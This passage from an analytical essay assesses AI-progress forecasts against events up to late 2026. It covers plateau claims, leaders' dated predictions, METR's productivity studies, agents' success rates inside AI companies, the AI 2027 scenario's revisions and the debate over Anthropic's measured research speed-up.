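If these arguments are right, progress will slow but not stop. If training computing grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate for chip sales, instead of 4.8-fold, scores on the Epoch index would rise by around nine points a year instead of 16, a drop of about 42%. This assumes that scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of computing. Ord's argument likewise implies a return to roughly the pace before 2024, when METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months.

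A slowdown could also lead to further slowing. Bengio warned that investors putting trillions into AI expect advances to continue at the current pace, and that a stall could cause a financial crash. After a crash, companies could afford fewer chips, and progress would slow further. Constantin reports that the AI100 panel wrote that AI "is not yet paying its way", so this risk is real even though Anthropic's revenue, about $65 billion a year in September, was higher than its spending on computing.

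Another new method could offset all this, though nobody can predict when one will come. AI that speeds up AI research could too. Anthropic's researchers said Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, but such self-reports tend to be far too high. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated about 1.6 times. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so Todd estimates that a 1.6-fold gain in researchers' productivity speeds up overall progress by only about 20%. That would not be enough to cancel a 42% drop, though the effect may grow as models improve.

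### Why past failures don't refute the next claim

Plateau claims have a bad record, but that is a weak reason to dismiss the next one, because we should expect a run of failed claims even if a plateau is coming. If progress does slow in 2028, for example, every claim that it would slow between 2022 and 2027 will still have been wrong.

Nearly five years have passed since Marcus's essay without a lasting slowdown. If one had a 15% chance of starting in any given year, the chance of going five years without one would be 44%. If the yearly chance were 50%, it would be only 3%. The record is therefore strong evidence against anyone who thought each year that a slowdown was as likely as not, but hardly any evidence against Bengio, who thought one was possible but unlikely.

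The reasons behind the claims have also changed. Marcus wrote about understanding and Sutskever about the supply of text. AI got past those problems, but that is weak evidence that it will get past limits on the supply of electricity. Sceptics have repeatedly assumed, wrongly, that the method in use at the time was the only one available. The arguments about reinforcement learning and long reasoning may rest on the same mistake, since a new method could make both irrelevant. The arguments about money, chips and power are stronger, because they apply to any method that needs a lot of computing.

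A claim that progress will plateau in 2027 can now be precise enough to be proved wrong. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the record on the Epoch index rose by about 15 points a year. Extending that trend gives 169 in November 2026 and 184 a year later. If progress ran at half that pace from late 2026, the record in November 2027 would be about 177, only three points above Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174. That score was already five points above the trend, so someone who measured from it could call a record of 184 a sharp slowdown, even though it would match the earlier trend.

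## Which forecasts promised too much?

Critics who expected a plateau underestimated AI, but some of the field's most prominent figures have overestimated it. They predicted that AI would replace a group of workers or surpass every human by a certain date, and it did not. A few of these predictions came true later, at least in part. Others were wrong about the effect on jobs, even where the technology largely worked.

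### Four predictions with dates

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

Elon Musk, who founded xAI, wrote in March 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". In January 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". Two months later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". He said AI might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months.

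Todd proposes correcting for promises like these by assuming that what company leaders expect in six months will take six to 18 months. He says this would have worked pretty well. The third column of the table applies the upper end of his range, three times the promised wait.

| Prediction | Deadline | Deadline at three times the wait | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton: AI better than radiologists | 2021 | 2031 | Better on some images, but no fall in demand for radiologists |
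| Musk: AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | August 2029 | Not by the deadline |
| Altman: agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | At OpenAI, by mid-2026 |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | September 2026 | At Anthropic, 70% to 90% by January 2026 |

### Late or wrong?

Amodei's prediction came true late at his own company and was false for the industry at the time he named. Google said in October 2025 that AI generated nearly half of its code. Amodei claimed the same month that AI already wrote 90% of the code at Anthropic, but three months later a company spokesperson told Fortune the figure was between 70% and 90%. Amodei hadn't said whose code his prediction covered, so his supporters and critics could each choose the reading that suited them.

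Even a correct forecast of the share of code AI will write is a poor guide to how much more work programmers will get done. Suppose programmers spend 30% of their time writing code and the rest on planning, reviewing and meetings. If AI takes over 90% of the writing without adding any checking, it saves 27% of their time, so each programmer can do about 1.4 times as much, whereas someone who heard "90% of the code" might have imagined ten times as much.

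Agents also joined the workforce later than Altman predicted, even at OpenAI. OpenAI writes that its median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026. Until June, agents in the research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August they were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, which fairly counts as joining a workforce, about six months after the deadline. Altman's other claim, about the output of companies in general, is much harder to settle, and it can't be given a Brier score because he said only that it "may" happen.

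Musk's claim has no agreed test. By the end of 2025 the best models knew more facts than any person and had reached gold-medal level in a mathematics contest, but still failed at things most adults find easy. Evidence from inside OpenAI also counts against the claim. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the pretraining researchers on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, credited people with every central idea. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's Codex. In January 2026 Musk moved his date to the end of that year, or 2027 at the latest.

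Hinton was partly right about images, since some programs match specialists at finding particular diseases on particular kinds of scan, but his conclusion about jobs was wrong. In 2025, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that American hospitals were offering a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology and that radiologists earned $520,000 a year on average. Hinton told The New York Times the same year that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

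Better software need not have reduced the number of radiologists, because they spend only part of their time interpreting images (36% in a study Mousa cites). If AI did all of that work, each radiologist could handle about 1.56 times as many patients (1/0.64), so hospitals would need fewer radiologists only if demand for scans grew by less than 56%. Cheaper and faster scans tend to increase demand. In practice, AI does much less than all of the reading, because most programs look for only one or a few conditions.

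Todd's rule works well for the predictions by Altman and Amodei if we judge them by events at their own companies. It can't be tested yet on the other two, because their timelines were long and the tripled deadlines haven't arrived. Hinton was not a company leader in any case. The rule fails for an older promise. In April 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tripling that wait gives a deadline of spring 2024, but Tesla didn't start a service until June 2025, and then with only a handful of cars.

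OpenAI has also met one of its targets on time. In autumn 2025 it set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and on 6 September it announced that it had one. But OpenAI wrote the definition and judged the result. The definition includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but it sets no minimum success rate. In October, OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. Company leaders seem most reliable about what their next models will do, which they can partly see already, and less reliable about how quickly other people will benefit.

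### Why ability on tests overstates usefulness

When chatbots began to pass for people in conversation, they reached a goal that researchers had discussed for decades. In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI conceded that this brought some great new products "and not much about the world changed".

Much of the gap comes from reliability. When METR first published its time horizon, in early 2025, the best model had a 50% horizon of about an hour. Epoch AI points out that its 80% horizon was only around 15 minutes, and that real tasks often need a success rate of 95% or more. Under METR's formula, those two horizons imply that the odds of success are roughly inversely proportional to the length of the task. The odds are 1 to 1 at an hour and 4 to 1 at 15 minutes. A 95% success rate requires odds of 19 to 1, which the model would reach only on tasks of about three minutes.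 For a 99% success rate, the tasks could be no longer than about 36 seconds.

These last two figures extend the curve well beyond the evidence. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. He is right about the missing data, and without it nobody can say exactly how short the reliable horizon is.

Tests also leave out the untidy parts of a job. Lee writes that in a real workplace it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, goals change, and people may disagree about whether the finished work is good. METR tried to measure this by rating its own tasks for "messiness". Todd reports that models did worse on the messier tasks than on the tidier ones but improved at a similar rate on both, which suggests that useful ability will be delayed but will still arrive. However, none of METR's tasks was as messy as original research.

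In March 2026 METR reported that maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. A forecaster could have predicted the benchmark score perfectly and still overestimated the number of usable fixes by a factor of about two.

### Developers who felt faster

METR's 2025 randomised trial is the best-known evidence that test scores and usefulness can diverge. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, of about two hours each, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best coding models at the time.

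The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). After the trial, they still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a time saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

The trial is weak evidence about programmers in general. These developers knew their projects very well, so they had less to gain from help than newcomers would. The projects also had high standards that AI code often failed to meet, and about half of the developers had never used Cursor before. The mistaken self-reports may be the more lasting result, because companies often rely on staff surveys to judge whether AI saves time.

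METR began a follow-up later in 2025 with newer models. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI saved time.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that recent models probably do speed developers up materially, and that the raw figures underestimate the speedup. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who joined, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made working without AI even less attractive.

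Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. If she keeps the five that AI speeds up out of the study, METR will measure no benefit, even though AI cuts her total working time by a quarter.

Developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes the time per task misleading. If three tasks take two hours each by hand, a developer needs six hours in total. With three agents running in parallel, each task might take three hours, but the developer would finish all three in that time. A study that timed each task separately would record a 50% slowdown, even though the developer finished in half the time. METR now considers this form of randomised trial unreliable and is looking for other methods, such as automated analysis of what agents did.

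### Nine minutes and sixteen minutes

Records of agents at work avoid some of these problems, because nobody has to give up AI for the study. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses records that Google and OpenAI published about their own research staff. It finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time at Google on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes, and at OpenAI on tasks that would take 16 minutes. The task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six and nine hours.

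For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to read agents' sessions, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent had succeeded, leaving out cases with an uncertain outcome. Nobody timed humans on these tasks, whereas most of METR's tasks have human times. Naam then raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Google published a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon, its autumn 2026 model, but the chart covers a single period and so can't show a trend.

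The longer horizons come from a rule of thumb. Among models that METR has tested, every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. GPT-6 Astra scores about five points more than Claude Mythos Preview, so its horizon should be about twice as long. Naam's figure of four hours for Mythos gives Astra eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's lower figure for Mythos gives Astra just over six, which is about 23 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. The exact multiple is uncertain, but a gap remains under any reasonable estimate.

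A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. If ability on real work doubled every four months, it would reach today's benchmark figure in 20 months, and the abilities forecast from benchmarks would arrive 20 months late. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October.

OpenAI published success rates for tasks in two length bands, which allow a rough check. The last two rows of the table come from fitting the kind of curve METR uses to each month's two rates, treating the bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

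| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, similar to the pace of METR's benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Agents became much better at long tasks, but their success rate also fell less steeply as tasks got longer. This would happen if many of the remaining failures had little to do with length. For example, an unclear request can make an agent fail a ten-minute task as easily as a five-hour one.

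The 80% figure is also sensitive to small changes in the data. If the October rate for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the same method would give 24 minutes, and at 37% it would give less than ten. The evidence supports Naam's claim that the tasks AI does reliably inside these companies are much shorter than the benchmark charts imply. His claim that progress is slow holds at 80% reliability but probably not at 50%. Which level matters more depends on how serious a failure would be.

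### Do staff hand over harder tasks?

The main objection to Naam's comparison is that researchers give agents harder or vaguer work as models improve. Success rates would then rise slowly even if the models were getting much better, just as a doctor's patients might recover less often once she became good enough to be sent the most serious cases.

Requests have changed. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of individual Codex users who gave it at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Part of that rise may reflect heavier use. If one request in a hundred is that long, someone who makes ten requests has about a 10% chance of including one, and someone who makes a hundred has about a 63% chance.

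OpenAI compares tasks within the same band of estimated length, so longer tasks can't explain the low success rates. A change in the mix of tasks could explain them only if tasks of the same length became harder or vaguer, and no published figure shows whether they did. A change in the mix could also have made agents look better than they are. According to Infobae, OpenAI itself warns that part of the improvement may come from what researchers choose to delegate.

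Agents' overall success rate can rise without any improvement in the model if more of the requests are for tasks they already do well. There is some evidence of such a shift. OpenAI's September report describes notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs. These are two of the things agents do best, with success rates of 72% and 79%, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Suppose half of all requests were for monitoring and half were for code to run finished models, where agents succeed 25% of the time. The overall rate would be 52%. If monitoring grew to 70% of requests, the rate would rise to 63%.

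If the extrapolated horizon of nine hours were right, agents would succeed on more than 80% of tasks that take four to eight hours, but they succeeded on 35%. For the objection to explain that gap, about 56% of the tasks would have to be hopeless. Even then, a company that wants to know how much work it can hand over would care about the 35%, because vague requests are part of the work. The objection is a better defence of the models' underlying ability than of forecasts about their usefulness. OpenAI could measure improvement properly by giving old and new models the same sample of real requests.

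OpenAI's researchers value the agents despite the failures. Infobae reports that in one internal poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. They also have to check the agents' work, since work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports.

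It is unsettled whether all this speeds up research as a whole. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although agents had automated some parts. But according to Naam, METR estimated that Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the change. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think increased spending explains much of the change.

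### Business adoption and jobs

AI adoption outside the AI companies at first looked much weaker than investors had hoped. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks firms whether they have recently used AI "in producing goods and services". Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated from the November 2025 results that the employment-weighted share of firms using AI had fallen by a percentage point to 11%. The fall was sharpest at firms with more than 250 employees, which have the most money to spend on AI.

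That figure is a year old, and the question's wording probably made it too low. A manager might not count staff who use a chatbot to write emails as using AI to produce goods. When the bureau later asked about AI in any business function, the share was much higher. Workers' answers also differed from the firms', and showed more AI use at the end of 2025 than most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had predicted. Anyone who expected demand to collapse would also have been wrong, since revenue was far above the forecasts.

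Use of agents has since grown quickly from a low base. Johnston and colleagues found that the number of active Codex users rose more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth among people who were not software developers. Almost everyone at OpenAI used it, but use elsewhere was lower and more uneven. Most of the paper's authors work for OpenAI, and the paper measures activity, which is easier to increase than profit. For example, the typical OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much AI text and code in June 2026 as in November 2025, but that doesn't show that they became 13 times as productive.

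Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment, and none have appeared. The exceptions inferred what would happen to jobs directly from what AI could do, as Hinton did with radiologists.

Young workers may be the first affected by AI. Stanford economists led by Erik Brynjolfsson found in payroll records that employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen behind in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development. AI is a plausible cause, because it can do many of the simple tasks that firms give to beginners. But technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and interest rates rose at about the same time, so economists disagree about how much of the gap is due to AI.

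In May 2025, Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. One year has passed without anything close to either, but the forecast runs until May 2030.

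## How has the AI 2027 scenario compared with events?

*AI 2027* is a detailed story of how AI could surpass people within a few years, whereas the company leaders' promises were mostly a sentence long. The scenario includes enough figures for readers to compare it with events. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, was the lead author.

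### The story and its loop

In AI 2027, AI agents improve quickly during 2025 and 2026, and economic disruption begins at the end of 2026. AI then surpasses people at many kinds of intellectual work in 2027, and the story splits into two possible endings, according to a summary in Observer.

The scenario's plot depends on a feedback loop in which coding agents speed up AI research, and the better models that result make better coding agents. Suppose a new generation of models normally takes 12 months to develop. If the first generation speeds progress to 1.7 times its normal rate, the second takes about seven months, and if the second speeds it to three times the normal rate, the third takes four. The three generations take 23 months instead of 36. Diminishing returns slow the loop because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Progress keeps getting faster only if AI's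 help grows more quickly than the difficulty of the next improvement.

AI 2027 describes the path its authors thought most likely, not their median forecast, and the two can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with smaller chances in each later year. The most likely single year is 2027, but the median falls in 2030. If the milestone doesn't arrive in 2027, that is weak evidence against the forecaster, who gave that outcome an 80% chance. A detailed story is also less likely than any of its parts. If it has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance, the chance that all ten happen is about 35%.

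### How the authors graded themselves

In February 2026 the authors compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with events and estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Their later estimates were higher, first "more like 75%" and then 70% to 90%.

If progress held steady at 65% of the scenario's pace, an event that the scenario placed in April 2027, two years after publication, would happen in May 2028. At 75% it would happen in December 2027, and at 90% in the middle of 2027. This arithmetic is unreliable, though, because slow early progress also delays the help that AI gives to later research.

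A single pace also hides large differences between areas. AI companies' revenue was well ahead of the scenario. Agents did well at coding but badly in some consumer products. Observer reports, for example, that a trial of OpenAI's Instant Checkout with Walmart had underwhelming results. The scenario was least accurate about the length of tasks AI can do alone. In an accompanying chart, AI could by now complete software tasks that take a person months. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates that this is more than 100 times too long for real tasks inside AI companies, though it acknowledges the scenario authors' warning that benchmark times and real times might differ greatly.

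### Dates that moved both ways

The authors forecast several milestones, which they define by what an AI company would choose to do:

- With an automated coder, the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- With a superhuman AI researcher, it would rather rely on AI alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI.
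- Top-expert-dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually every task, and could automate all white-collar work.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| About January 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median late 2029 |
| February 2026 | The authors | Artificial general intelligence | 2029 to 2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
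| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| Before November 2026 | Eli Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | Median about 2030 |
| November 2026 | All the authors of the update | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | All the authors of the update | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

The April revision combined new data with new judgements. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how quickly METR's time horizon doubles from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the 80% horizon that he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

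In a simple calculation, these changes shorten the forecast by about two years. The record 80% horizon that April was about 1.5 hours, and a working year is about 2,000 hours. Reaching a horizon of three working years takes 12 doublings, or five and a half years at the old rate. Reaching one working year takes 10.4 doublings, or about three and a half years at the new rate. Roughly nine months of the difference comes from lowering the required horizon, and what horizon to require is a matter of opinion. Kokotajlo's dates were earlier than either result, partly because his model allows progress to speed up.

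By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had stopped relying on the time horizon alone, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they preferred to track how much AI speeds up engineers. They subtract one from the speed-up factor, estimate how fast the result doubles, and extend that trend. For example, if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast and the 0.5 doubles every six months, they will be twice as fast after six months and three times as fast after a year. The new methods moved the forecasts only slightly earlier.

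The forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later, as one would hope if they were responding to evidence, whereas the surveys of AI researchers have repeatedly shifted in one direction. But the forecasters' largest move, in November, came mainly from one report about one company.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

That report was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, including training compute, headcount, staff surveys and the scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

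The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They said they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

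Anthropic had earlier reported a speed-up of 1.7 in the documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this estimate very uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted human researchers, with only early signs that it could soon make important contributions on its own. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated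 as very weak evidence.

METR didn't expect a shortage of computing, data or new ideas to stop further progress within 12 months. But it wasn't confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

### From 1.9 to 1.7

Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that METR's estimates implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Simple arithmetic gives the same figure. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI adds 0.72, which without the other causes would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

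The authors calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, which reaches that speed around April 2027. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, gave a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

Making AI progress 1.7 times as fast takes much more than making researchers 1.7 times as productive, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

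software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If research computing stays on its old trend, researchers must be 2.6 times as productive to make software progress 1.7 times as fast. The required gain is larger if some progress comes from bigger training runs, which more productive researchers don't make cheaper. By the same formula, staff who really were 12 times as productive would make software progress almost four times as fast, about double what METR found.

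A 2.6-fold gain is at least possible. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful when AI can easily write long programs. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

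### Was it AI, and was it 1.9?

The estimate depends heavily on how METR analyses the scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's explanations for the lower figure are that Anthropic's earlier results may have been too low, which would make its recent rise look larger than it was, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

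The lower figure also fits a simpler explanation, that Anthropic started behind its rivals and caught up. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that this explains much of the acceleration visible in public data. Catching up can happen only once, so a forecaster who extends a catch-up rate into 2027 will predict too much progress. METR lists an unusually slow start between 2023 and 2025 as a reason it might be overestimating the change.

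AECI also consists mainly of tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may rise faster than usefulness on open-ended research. METR acknowledges this but notes that the index has also sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects.

The objection about other inputs concerns the 80%. According to the same essay, the economists Imas and Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to increased spending and other inputs, and leave open how much came from AI. METR's result about training compute doesn't answer their objection, because companies also use computing for experiments, and spending on experiments can speed up even when training runs grow at their usual rate.

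Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. If research labour and computing power grow in step, labour accounts for 55% of the extra progress on a logarithmic scale. If a fifth of the acceleration has causes unrelated to AI, as METR guesses, AI's direct share falls to 44% (0.8 × 0.55). Tadepalli also concludes that this share is below half.

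Arguably, Anthropic bought the extra computing because AI had made it worth buying, so AI deserves some of the credit for that too. But the distinction matters for a forecast, because if the loop needs more computing in every cycle, it can go only as fast as companies can buy chips and electricity.

The table shows how much of the speed-up is due to AI under different answers to these two disputes.

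| Total speed compared with before October 2025 | Speed due to AI if its share is 80% | Speed due to AI if its share is 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 1.9 |

Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. If the figure of 1.4 for all developers is right, events roughly matched that expectation, and there is little reason to move the dates in *AI 2027* by years.

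### The evidence that outsiders can't see

Outsiders cannot settle these disputes, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had submitted a report of about 100 pages and agreed that Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public now has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

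Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied the same day that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He also promised Anthropic's own analysis of its speed "in the coming weeks". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

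Anthropic had already published a less alarming account of its research speed than the one it kept private. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one indicator implied a 1.97-fold speedup. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but most readers would have assumed a much lower one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

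Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check on Anthropic while it depends on the company's cooperation. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also quotes a sceptic who said the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", but she too says the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

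### A superhuman AI researcher in 2027?

Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of predicting when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste" (its judgement about which ideas are worth trying) gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending its staff's estimates of how much faster they work gives mid-2028.

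These results agree fairly well, but they are not independent. They rely on data from a single company, Anthropic, including its staff's opinions of their own productivity. If Anthropic's recent pace came from catching up, or if its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did, several of the methods will give dates that are too early.

The earliest date comes from the authors' main model. They kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026, and the median date among those was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May gave a later date. Because the model gave a speed-up of 1.7-fold or more such a low probability, this method relies on a small and unusual part of its simulations.

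Someone who trusted the old model would not have accepted the 1.7 figure so readily. Suppose the model gave it a 4% chance, and METR's findings are ten times as likely if the figure is right as if it is wrong. The odds then rise from 4:96 to 40:96, a probability of only 29%. The authors instead decided that their model had been wrong. They may be right, since nobody had tested it on a speed-up like this before, but they have not worked out why it failed, and they call their analysis of the question highly preliminary.

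Mowshowitz thinks the AI 2027 forecasts have moved in the right direction, but he still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he warns that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the baseline when it is only a possibility. The AI 2027 forecasts assume that companies do not deliberately slow down. If companies do slow down, 2027 could end without a superhuman AI researcher and the forecasts would remain untested.

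## Why do claims about AI progress often mislead?

People often complain that AI research and the arguments around it produce more heat than light. To make that complaint more useful, we can define an informative claim as one that changes what people should predict, regardless of how thrilling or scathing it sounds.

A claim is weaker evidence the more likely people would be to make it if it were false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model can prove unsolved theorems, and its developer announces that it can. If the developer would always announce a real success, but would also claim success a fifth of the time when the model had failed, the announcement should raise the odds from 5:95 to 5:19, a probability of 21%. If the developer would make the same announcement whether or not the model had succeeded, the probability should stay at 5%. Similarly, a critic who calls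 every new model a disappointment gives readers no information about the next one.

### Overclaiming

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) suggests that researchers test an explanation by asking whether they would rely on it to make predictions or to get a system working. Many published explanations fail this test. One study found that a series of gains that researchers had credited to new network designs came from better tuning of the training settings. With equally good tuning, a design hardly changed since 1997 did best. Anyone who believed the original papers would have expected more new designs to bring more gains.

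Comparisons between AI and people can also mislead. A 2017 paper described software that classified skin cancer as well as a dermatologist. Lipton and Steinhardt object that dermatologists must handle many kinds of patients and unexpected changes, while the software had shown low error only on images much like its training images.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent example, in which an AI system correctly diagnosed at least 80% of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. But the doctors were generalists, and the researchers did not let them use a search engine or consult a colleague. The result is a poor guide to how the system would compare with a doctor who can look things up.

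Lipton and Steinhardt took some of their examples from their own papers and most of the others from well-known researchers, to avoid embarrassing students. The examples show that these habits occur in good work, but not how common they are.

### Underclaiming

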